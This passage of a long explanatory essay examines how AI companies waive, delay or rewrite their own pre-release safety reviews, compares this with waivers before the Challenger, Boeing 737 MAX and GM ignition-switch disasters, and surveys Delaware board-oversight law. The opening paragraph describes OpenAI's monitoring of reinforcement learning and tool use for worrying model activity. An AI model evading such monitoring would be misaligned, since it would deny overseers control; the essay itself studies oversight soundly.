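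After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI replaced one such judgement with a fixed threshold. Constantin reports that the company now requires close monitoring of all reinforcement learning on models at or above a capability level it calls Sol. Since 7 August 2026 it has also monitored Astra whenever the model runs with tools. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing cost. A fixed threshold leaves less to argue about than a fresh decision for each model, but somebody still has to decide whether each new model falls below Sol, and the extra cost is a motive to decide that it does.

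A partner can also deploy a model before the review, as Microsoft reportedly did with GPT-4 in India. The developer could then say, accurately, that it had not released anything itself.

### "The report will follow"

In early February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and analyses what it finds over many steps. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February, and Nolan and Kahn cited it as another late report. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had carried out "rigorous safety testing" and its framework's evaluations before making the tool available to Pro subscribers. It rated the tool Medium in all four areas it then tracked, and its rules at the time allowed it to release models rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. If this is accurate, OpenAI did the review on time but published it late.

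Delay still matters because outsiders cannot object to a weak test until people are already using the model. It also puts the people writing up the results in an awkward position. If they had concluded during those weeks that deep research deserved a High rating, they would have had to report that OpenAI had already broken its own rule. If the card dated each test, readers could check that the testing came before the release.

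Google called the report "forthcoming" without giving a date, so it was hard to say when the report became late. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to publish its results for "major deployments", but it also sets no deadline and doesn't define "major".

### Exemptions written into the rules

Some exemptions are written into the frameworks, so a company that uses one properly is following its own rules. The best known is the clause, described earlier, that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival releases a model without safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The critic Gary Marcus took the clause as a sign that OpenAI's decisions depend more on competition than on safety.

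There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's clause. If an unprotected system of equal power is already public, an attacker can use that one instead, so OpenAI's restrictions prevent less harm. The clause changes only how strong the safeguards must be, so SAG would still review the model. And because OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. The weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

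Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit, as printed on the deep research card, applied to a model's score after safeguards, and under the new text a High model still needs sufficient safeguards before release.

The 2025 text also required OpenAI to halt further development of any model rated Critical for cyberattacks until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be such a model, and the company paused work on it. On 1 September, OpenAI gave Astra the rating and set out the stronger safeguards it would require. Having specified them, OpenAI could resume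 development within its rules, because it also decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Whether it should have resumed depends on the quality of those safeguards.

Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It is exempt from updating a model's report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. If that release is delayed, the old report could stay out of date for more than a month.

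A company can also stop tracking a danger. OpenAI rated deep research for persuasion, but two months later it removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework*, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that it would rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Removing a category exempts every later model, but OpenAI did it publicly, so people could object the same day. OpenAI brought manipulation back in its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it calls its approach exploratory and again favours monitoring after release.

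### Rule changes close to a launch

When a company waives a rule for one release, the published text doesn't change, so readers go on believing that every model meets the rule. To change the rule itself, the company has to get the approval its procedure requires. The new wording then applies to every later model, and people can compare it with the old version and complain. But a change made just before a launch can serve the same purpose as a waiver.

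In May 2025, critics accused Anthropic of lowering a security standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. Anthropic's policy sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. The security part of ASL-3 is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves that ASL-3 had to stop. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called the change a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

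Anthropic said that it had chosen ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it, and that its policy allowed this. If the model did not need ASL-3, Anthropic may have been able to release it without the footnote. But the footnote changed what Anthropic could claim, because ASL-3 now required less protection against insiders than it had two weeks earlier. It isn't clear whether the company's security would have met the old wording. Unlike a waiver, though, the change appeared in a public changelog, and the new version stayed in force for nine months.

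How easily people can find a change matters too. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* alleged that Anthropic had abandoned a 2023 promise about ASL-4, the next safety level up. The outlet later clarified that Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight this change but linked to a redline (a copy with the edits marked) that discussed it.

Sometimes a company breaks a rule first and changes it afterwards. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged the risk to have been minimal, and in the new version it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said it had failed to meet the full letter of the old policy, though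 the extension could look like rewriting the rule to fit the lapse. The company could instead have argued that the ambiguous deadline had never meant exactly three months.

Changing the rules through the proper procedure is sometimes easy. At OpenAI, the person who decides on releases also decides on changes to the *Preparedness Framework*. For the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish material changes within 30 days of making them, so it could release a model under a new rule before the public had seen it.

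These texts also change quickly. Anthropic (2026) says it rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The current version, 3.4, was the fifth in less than five months. In May the company had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new one better matched the threat that concerned it. A threshold determines which models need extra protection, so changing it can bring models under a rule or remove them from it. Because the rules can differ between versions, anyone claiming an exemption has to give the version as well as the clause.

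### Why companies need exemptions

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. Automated tests can run on every covered model, but expert work takes far more time and money. OpenAI also expected most releases to need few new safeguards, because those from earlier releases would still work. If SAG had to examine every bug fix as closely as a new frontier model, its members would either delay harmless updates or start approving updates without reading the evidence. Approving them unread is worse for safety than an honest exemption, because the file would show a review that nobody had done.

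Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. It extended its testing interval partly because it thought the shorter deadline led to rushed, lower-quality work. It said the three-day delay had produced better tests. This is the company's assessment of its own lapse, but rushed testing can plausibly miss what a model can do.

### Telling a sound exemption from a bypass

To judge whether an exemption was sound, it helps to know who made the decision, what text they relied on, whether they decided before or after the company set the launch date, and whether anyone wrote the decision down.

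Whoever the rules name should decide whether a model is subject to review. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. A product manager with a launch to deliver or a spokesperson answering a reporter can pass on SAG's decision but cannot substitute their own.

A claimed exemption should rest on a specific clause in the version of the review policy in force at the time, and the facts should fit that clause. Calling a model "only a preview" doesn't exempt it if the policy covers every public release. Nor does a lawyer's view that no statute requires a review, when the company's own policy requires one.

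It is easier to agree to a review before a launch date is set than after. Once customers and the press expect a model on Tuesday, anyone who asks for two more weeks of tests is proposing a public delay. An exemption claimed after that can still be honest, since plans change and models turn out differently than expected, but it deserves a closer look. For the cases in the table, the companies have not disclosed whether they decided on the exemption before setting a launch date.

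| Case | Who decided | Text relied on | Public record of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | The legal department, by Murati's account of what Altman told her; she said Kwon's account did not match | None reported | None |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Not disclosed | The term "frontier model", with no clause cited | A spokesperson's statement to TechCrunch |
| Deep research, 2025 | Not disclosed | None reported for the late card | A card published weeks later, which says testing came before launch |
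| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Not disclosed | Google's practice of reporting on models past the experimental stage | Statements to the press, then a card about three weeks after launch |
| Anthropic's insider footnote, 2025 | The board, if Anthropic followed its 2023 commitment on policy changes | Version 2.2 of its policy | A changelog and a redline |

Results on these points do not prove that a company bypassed its review or that a model is safe. OpenAI may have made a careful internal decision about GPT-4.1 without publishing it. Even when the right people follow the right clause, they can misjudge what a model can do.

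The written record matters most, because without one nobody can later establish the other three facts. For GPT-4.1, half a page would have been enough to list the clause and its version, the stronger model OpenAI had already tested, any quick tests of GPT-4.1, the name of whoever decided, and the date.

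## What accident investigations found about waivers and legal departments

Most of what the public knows about skipped reviews at AI companies comes from one lawsuit, and the court never ruled on those events. Investigators of some older disasters had much better evidence, because they could read internal documents, question the people who made the decisions, and see the results. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and General Motors' ignition switch recall, people inside each organisation had seen signs of the problem and found a reason to proceed anyway.

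### The Challenger launch constraint

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, and NASA counted on the second as a backup. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that NASA had repeatedly waived its own rules about these seals.

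NASA headquarters issued the first waiver on 28 March 1983, days before the next shuttle flew. NASA required critical systems to survive a single failure, but tests had shown that the backup seal might not work once the joint flexed under pressure. Two officials told the commission that headquarters waived the requirement so that the shuttle could fly. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied this. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme at the time, said he had assumed there would still be a working backup most of the time. Senior managers therefore considered this waiver, but Lunney's view of the joint was more optimistic than the assessment in the official hazard list. Many later problem reports still described the joint as having a backup.

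In June 1985, engineers took apart a joint from a shuttle that had flown in April. The main seal had never sealed, and hot gas had eaten into the backup. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint stood until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy had the authority both to impose the constraint and to waive it, and he then waived it for each of the next six flights.

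When the commission asked Mulloy what a constraint meant, he said that managers had to "address" the problem before each flight by showing that the latest damage was within their experience and that their earlier analysis still held. This was much easier than meeting the written rule, which was about whether the damage would happen again, not whether it was worse than before. Each time a damaged seal came back from a successful flight, similar damage became easier to accept, which Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared to Russian roulette.

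NASA's readiness reviews were supposed to catch such problems. Contractors certified their parts in writing to project managers like Mulloy. The project managers reported to the programme manager, who reported to headquarters. NASA's rules required project offices to tell the programme manager about launch constraints, but Marshall did not. The Presidential Commission found that neither the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, nor the head of space flight, Jesse Moore, nor the launch director, Gene Thomas, knew about the constraint or the six waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" about the O-ring concerns and that the review records would show it, but the commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any of the briefing documents.

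Headquarters did know about the damage. In July 1985, Marshall presented the failed seal to Moore and proposed testing the seals at higher pressure as a cure. Nobody told him that the higher pressure was already in use on other joints and was probably making the damage more common, because it blew holes in the protective putty. The commission judged that a headquarters briefing that August was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But the senior managers did not know that, under the booster project's own rules, the shuttle should not fly until somebody had resolved the problem or waived the constraint.

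By Challenger's last flight, the record showed neither the waiver nor an open problem that needed one. In December 1985, Marshall had asked Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, to request closure of long-open problems. Thiokol's Brian Russell listed 17 reasons for closing the one the waiver had covered, although his team was still looking for a fix. Asked why, he told the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he rejected the request but that the tracking staff marked the problem closed by mistake.

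Aldrich could have checked by asking for a list of open launch constraints, but little would have prompted him to ask. The Presidential Commission found that NASA had cut back the reporting rules in 1983, and that Marshall sent none of its monthly problem lists to the programme's managers in 1984 and 1985. Marshall's safety staff could also have raised the matter, but they worked for the director whose department developed the hardware.

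The waivers were only part of the cause of the accident. Mulloy's constraint covered the joint at the rocket's nozzle, but the joint that failed was between two segments of the rocket and had no constraint. Enforcing the constraint would still have kept Challenger on the ground until somebody dealt with the nozzle joint. There was another chance to stop the launch the night before, when Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the seals colder than 53°F. The forecast was far below that, but Thiokol's managers reversed the advice after Marshall officials challenged it, and Stanley Reinartz of Marshall decided not to tell Aldrich about the dispute. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known about it.

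The commission concluded that NASA had no system that made every level of management consider constraints and waivers. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* includes the commission's proposal for a safety panel that would report to the programme manager and cover launch criteria and flight readiness. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the investigating board (CAIB) again listed reliance on past success among the organisational causes.

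### The software on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings, so the software kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

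The Boeing 737 MAX needed certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also decided how much training pilots would need to switch from the previous 737. Boeing badly wanted to avoid simulator training. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so the FAA's decision could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

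In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on the 737. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". One of the people who agreed was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee with FAA permission to check Boeing's work on the agency's behalf. The committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA about the agreement. Describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system resembles calling an AI model a minor update.

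After that meeting, on 30 March 2016, the heads of the 737 MAX programme approved a redesign of MCAS that gave the software more power to move the plane's tail surface at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. Boeing did not reassess the system after the redesign or analyse what would happen if parts of it failed.

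Boeing had other information that the FAA lacked. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. None of them reported it to the FAA, and Boeing told the committee that it had no duty to share the documents. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns about bad sensor data and repeated activation, but colleagues discounted the concerns, which never reached the FAA.

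The authorised representatives were best placed to check Boeing's description of MCAS, but Boeing employed them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, could also have checked it. He told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had gone badly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

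Boeing openly asked the FAA for a different exemption, which would let the 737 MAX do without a system that newer types of airliner have to help pilots prioritise warnings when several go off at once. Boeing said adding the system would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted the exemption. The committee thought the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes, so this exemption may also have been a mistake. But the FAA knew what it was exempting and why, and investigators could later find the request and judge the reasoning.

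The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, often in harsh language, but they acknowledged that some of the conduct they criticised broke no FAA rule. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee answered that if two planes of a compliant design could crash within five months, the regulations needed to be fixed.

The US Justice Department reached a narrower conclusion. In January 2021 it charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. One of them discovered in a simulator in November 2016 that MCAS worked at much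 lower speeds than the FAA had been led to believe, and the two pilots kept this from the agency. According to the agreement, the misconduct was not pervasive and senior management had not facilitated it.

Prosecutors later charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement, but made a new deal in 2025 to drop the case. The next section covers a separate lawsuit by shareholders against Boeing's directors.

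### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine would cut out, the driver would lose power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would no longer work. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, about a decade after its engineers first heard of the stalling. Its board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long, and he reported that May.

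Valukas traced much of the delay to how GM classified the problem. Engineers who looked into the stalling in 2004 and 2005 treated it as a customer convenience issue because drivers could still steer and brake, though with more effort. Cost would not have been a reason to leave it unfixed if they had called it a safety defect, but as a convenience issue it went to committees that weighed the price of each fix and rejected several. GM instead sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that they give customers who complained a key insert to reduce the swing of the key ring.

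The engineers were right that the cars could still be steered, but they had missed that turning the key also disabled the airbags, even though GM had designed the cars that way. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in 2007 while investigating a fatal crash, and GM had a copy of the trooper's report in its files for years. In 2006, Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, had approved a stronger version without changing the part number. Because the part number was the same, GM's later investigators could not understand why newer cars had fewer airbag failures.

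GM's in-house lawyers saw the problem through lawsuits, which families brought after crashes in which the airbags had not opened. The lawyers decided which cases to settle and for how much. From 2010, outside lawyers warned them that a jury might punish GM with heavy damages. The in-house lawyers pressed the engineers for an explanation, and GM opened an investigation in 2011, but it moved slowly and the lawyers did not raise the matter with the engineers' superiors. In 2013 an expert hired by one victim's family took switches apart and found that GM had changed the design. GM still did not order a recall until 2014.

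Michael Millikin, the general counsel, had to approve only the largest settlements. Valukas found that neither Millikin nor the board learned of the defect until February 2014. Millikin's department held the claim files, so he could have found the pattern earlier by asking for every fatal claim that involved the same model. He later told Congress that he would review every settlement involving a death or serious injury.

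GM linked 13 deaths to the switch at the time of the report, and a compensation fund it set up eventually accepted 124 death claims. The company dismissed 15 employees, including several lawyers. Valukas found no deliberate cover-up, but some senators questioned his independence because GM had commissioned and paid for his investigation and his law firm had worked for the company before.

GM's lawyers never said the switch was safe, and nobody seems to have kept the cars on sale by claiming they had. That differs from Murati's account of what Altman told her about GPT-4 Turbo. But the GM case shows that it can mean little for a matter to be "with legal", because GM's lawyers had this one for years and, for much of that time, mainly asked what each case would cost to settle.

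### What carries over to AI companies

An exemption can stay in place after the facts that justified it no longer hold. Describing MCAS as part of Speed Trim was more defensible before Boeing made it stronger, and calling the GM switch a convenience problem made sense only to someone who did not know about the airbags. An AI company that exempts a model from review faces the same risk when it later gives the model new tools, retrains it or opens it to more users. Whoever granted the exemption needs to hear about such changes. The FAA officials who approved the edit to the MAX manual did not know that Boeing had made MCAS stronger.

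Mulloy's case shows the risk of letting one person both impose and lift a restriction. He seems to have believed that the seals were safe enough, so the waivers probably felt to him like routine engineering judgements. A waiver can feel just as routine to an AI executive who thinks a model is harmless and has the power to release it. Someone else has to see the waiver and be told that it is one. Headquarters received plenty of information about damaged O-rings but did not learn that a constraint existed.

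Checking would often have taken little effort. Aldrich needed a list of constraints, Teal needed to ask how many sensors MCAS used, and Millikin needed a search of his own department's files. Murati made this kind of check when she talked to Kwon. But managers at the time had hundreds of possible questions and no particular reason to pick the ones that turned out to matter, so it is safer to have waivers reported automatically than to depend on someone to ask.

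These investigations also started from disasters, so they show how a bad waiver can get through but not what share of waivers are bad. NASA, Boeing and GM must have made many other exceptions that harmed nobody, and no commission counted them.

AI companies differ from these organisations in ways that mostly make bypasses harder to detect. Safety regulators could ground Boeing's planes or order GM to recall cars. They missed the problems for years, but their rules created records and duties that investigators could later use. Someone who skipped a voluntary review at an AI company did not necessarily deceive an official or break a law.

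The physical evidence was also much better. Engineers could measure how many thousandths of an inch a seal had lost, and investigators could recover a crashed plane's flight data. If an AI company skips a test for whether a model can help someone make a weapon, there is no damaged part to examine. Harm might appear much later, through a user the company cannot identify, or not at all. Microsoft's reported use of GPT-4 in India before its review caused no known disaster, so nobody had to investigate it the way NASA's waivers were investigated.

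Engineering standards were also more settled than those for AI. NASA had a written rule about backups, and GM had a specification for how hard the switch should be to turn, which the original switch did not meet. AI companies set their own thresholds, and experts still disagree about how to test for some of the dangers. An executive's judgement that a model falls below a threshold may therefore be impossible to clearly prove wrong.

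AI companies can withdraw a model from their own servers within hours, while GM had to repair millions of cars. They lose this advantage if they publish the model's weights. Replacing models quickly can also hide a problem. GM sold cars with the bad switch for years, long enough for a pattern of deaths to emerge, but an AI company may replace a model within months, before anyone has connected the first few incidents.

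## What Delaware law requires of boards and officers

After the two 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware. They argued that the directors had breached their oversight duty by failing to set up safety reporting and by ignoring warnings. They did not argue that the directors had designed the software badly or had known about its single sensor. The same oversight duty would apply to an AI company's directors who hear from the CEO that a model did not need its safety review. But courts interpret this duty narrowly, and shareholders who rely on it usually lose.

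### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

The duty is usually named after Caremark International, a health care company that paid doctors for consulting and research. Some of those doctors also sent Caremark patients whose bills the government paid, and federal law prohibited paying for such referrals. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and settlements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this, and the two sides agreed to a settlement. Chancellor William Allen, the head of Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, had to estimate how strong the claims were before he could approve it.

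Delaware's Supreme Court held in 1963 that directors need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they have no reason to suspect. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, read that ruling narrowly. Directors could assume that employees were honest unless they had grounds to suspect deception, but they also had to assure themselves that the company had a system for getting timely, accurate information to managers and the board. Allen left its details to the board's judgement, and thought that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make directors liable. He called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

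Allen thought the Caremark directors would very probably have won. Lawyers inside and outside the company had advised them that its contracts with doctors were lawful, though the law was unsettled, and Allen saw no evidence that the directors had been unreasonable to rely on that advice. His reasoning may be less helpful to a board that hears "legal has cleared it", because the Caremark directors appear to have heard from the experts themselves, the advice was about a statute, and the company had other checks, including an outside auditor and a contract guide that lawyers reviewed about once a year. Allen cautioned that his account of the facts came from a settlement record and did not deserve the weight of findings after a trial.

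The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). Employees of AmSouth, a bank, had opened accounts for two men who were running a Ponzi scheme, and the bank had failed to file legally required reports of its suspicions with the government. It paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Under the decision, directors can breach their oversight duty by utterly failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. Lawyers call a suit over the first failure an information-systems claim. A suit over the second is usually a red-flag claim, which alleges that the directors saw warnings and knowingly did nothing.

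In both kinds of claim, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. Holland classed such conduct as a breach of the duty of loyalty. This matters because Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Most large companies have such a clause, so shareholders who want money from directors have to show bad faith.

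AmSouth's directors won. An officer responsible for compliance with the reporting law had briefed the board every year, and a committee of directors had reviewed the programme every quarter. Federal regulators had found the board's oversight inadequate, but Holland wrote that the shareholders were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith". The directors were not liable even if employees had failed to tell them about problems.

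### Why most claims fail early

Shareholders who bring a derivative suit without first asking the board to sue must present specific facts showing that the board could not decide impartially. They usually argue that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability, so the complaint has to contain strong evidence of bad faith before the shareholders can question anyone under oath.

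Much of that evidence comes from section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets shareholders inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) notes that plaintiffs keep using these records to support oversight claims and that bad faith is still hard to plead. Delaware narrowed the section in 2025, mostly to formal records such as minutes and the papers that directors received. If an executive used a chat message to exempt a model from review, shareholders would probably not see the message. They would see whether the minutes mention the review, and in several cases a topic's absence from the minutes has been shareholders' best evidence.

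### Boards that heard what management chose to tell them

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In early 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people, and the company recalled everything it sold and laid off more than a third of its workers. According to WilmerHale's *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* (2019), state regulators had found more than 20 food safety failures at its plants between 2009 and 2013, and managers had received positive listeria tests. The board's minutes did not show that anyone had told the directors. Wilson Sonsini point out in their summary of the case that the only clearly relevant discussion in the minutes was about an outside auditor's praise for the company's sanitation.

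In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit by Blue Bell shareholders that the Court of Chancery had dismissed because managers regularly reported to the board on the company's operations. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) quotes Chief Justice Leo Strine, who wrote the opinion, as saying that a board must "try" to set up a reasonable board-level monitoring system. Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell because it sold only food. On the facts alleged, though, its directors had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. General business updates and nominal compliance with federal food rules were not enough.

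*Marchand* let the case continue but did not decide whether the directors were liable. The case became the first oversight claim to reach trial, in February and March 2026. Andy Kollman, Blue Bell's quality control manager at the time of the outbreak, testified that the company had found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011 and that the CEO at the time had stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). Paul Kruse, the former CEO, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that managers could walk into his office with concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). Letting managers bring concerns to the CEO does not inform the directors if the CEO is the person who stopped the tests.

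Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would probably win, though the court had seemed skeptical of their testimony about how problems reached them. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn reached a similar decision in the 737 MAX suit, letting both kinds of claim proceed against Boeing's directors. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. They alleged that managers reported to the board when they chose to, and that the reports contained favourable or strategic news. After the first crash, according to the complaint, the directors accepted the CEO's assurances that the plane was safe and treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. Zurn thought the shareholders had adequately alleged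 that the crash was a red flag and that the directors had ignored it. The directors settled that year for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) describes the settlement as one of the largest ever in a derivative suit.

A more recent case, about the drug maker Teligent, comes closest to the problem of a board that depends on management's account of a review. Between 2016 and 2021, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Teligent several letters about problems found in inspections. The board's audit committee dealt only with securities rules. Teligent went bankrupt in 2021. In September 2025, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick refused to dismiss an information-systems claim against the directors, who had pointed to times when managers told them about the FDA. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) reports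 her answer that a system is inadequate if it lets management decide whether and when to report.

McCormick dismissed the red-flag claim against the same directors. They had seen some of the FDA's warnings, but the complaint suggested that nobody had fully explained to them how serious the warnings were. The two kinds of claim are in tension because evidence that information did not reach the board makes it harder for shareholders to show that the directors knowingly ignored it.

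The directors later asked for permission to seek judgment without a trial, arguing that the plaintiff's own documents proved they had not "utterly failed" to set up a system. In August, McCormick (2026) denied permission on that point in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, writing that she was "far from convinced" the issues did not need a trial. She allowed the directors to argue that some of the case was filed too late.

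At Clovis Oncology, by contrast, the directors received plenty of information. In 2014 Clovis had no drugs on the market and depended heavily on one it was developing for lung cancer. Its trial protocol counted a patient as having responded only if a later scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk. Managers reported response rates that included unconfirmed cases, which made the drug look more effective. The board reviewed the trial at its meetings, and the shareholders alleged that the reports it saw were enough to show that managers were not following the protocol. In October 2019 Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights dismissed the claim that Clovis had no reporting system, because it had one, but let the claim that the board had ignored red flags continue.

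The Clovis directors knew the rule, or should have, and their own papers showed the departure from it. An AI company's directors could be in the same position if a report described a model's tests as complete but also showed that testers had skipped one the safety framework required. The directors would need to know the framework well enough to notice the omission.

### The duty of officers

For years it was unclear whether officers owed the oversight duty too. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that they do, in a suit against David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Laster reasoned that officers see far more of a company's daily business than directors do and often have to report problems to the board. Officers' duty usually covers only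 their own area of responsibility, which for a CEO is the whole company. But Laster added that they might have to speak up about a particularly serious red flag outside their area.

About five weeks later he dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had known about the harassment complaints but had responded with new policies, training and outside advisers. BCLP's *Recent Delaware Cases Clarify Caremark Oversight Duties for Directors and Executive Officers* (2023) quotes his test, under which a failure to act must be "sustained, systematic, or striking" enough to suggest bad faith. A single red flag can be enough if it is striking. The dismissal also ended the claim against Fairhurst, because an impartial board could now decide whether to sue him. So the ruling that officers owe the duty did not lead to a judgment against the officer.

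Zurn had dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers in 2021 for a similar reason. Shareholders often have to implicate the board before they can sue an executive, even when the executive misled the board. A deceived board may be able to decide impartially whether to sue the person who deceived it, so the decision stays with the board.

Segway, the scooter maker, avoided this obstacle by suing its former president, Judy Cai. It alleged that she had ignored problems with customer accounts and had not told the board about them. Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the oversight claim in December 2023. She held that officers, like directors, breach this duty only by acting in bad faith, and that the duty does not exist to punish executives for ordinary business problems. Segway had not alleged that Cai knowingly let the company break the law or ignored anything comparably serious.

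In the Teligent case, McCormick let claims proceed against the CEO and the chief scientific officer, who allegedly knew of regulatory problems in their own areas and did not report them to the board. She dismissed the claims against the chief financial officer, whose job did not include compliance with FDA rules. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025), a law review article, argues that the 2023 rulings made it easier to hold individual decision-makers accountable. *Segway* shows the limits of that change, since a company can identify the responsible officer and sue, but still lose if it cannot show bad faith.

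### Business risk and positive law

Most successful claims have involved a company that broke the law or a regulator's rules. Courts have been much less willing to hold directors liable for ignoring a danger that no law required them to control.

Citigroup lost billions of dollars on investments tied to risky mortgages in the financial crisis. Its shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had ignored years of public warnings about the housing market. In February 2009 Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. He distinguished failing to notice fraud or crime inside a company from failing to see that a business bet would go wrong. Companies make money by taking risks, and judges who held directors liable for misjudging a risk would be second-guessing decisions that corporate law leaves to boards.

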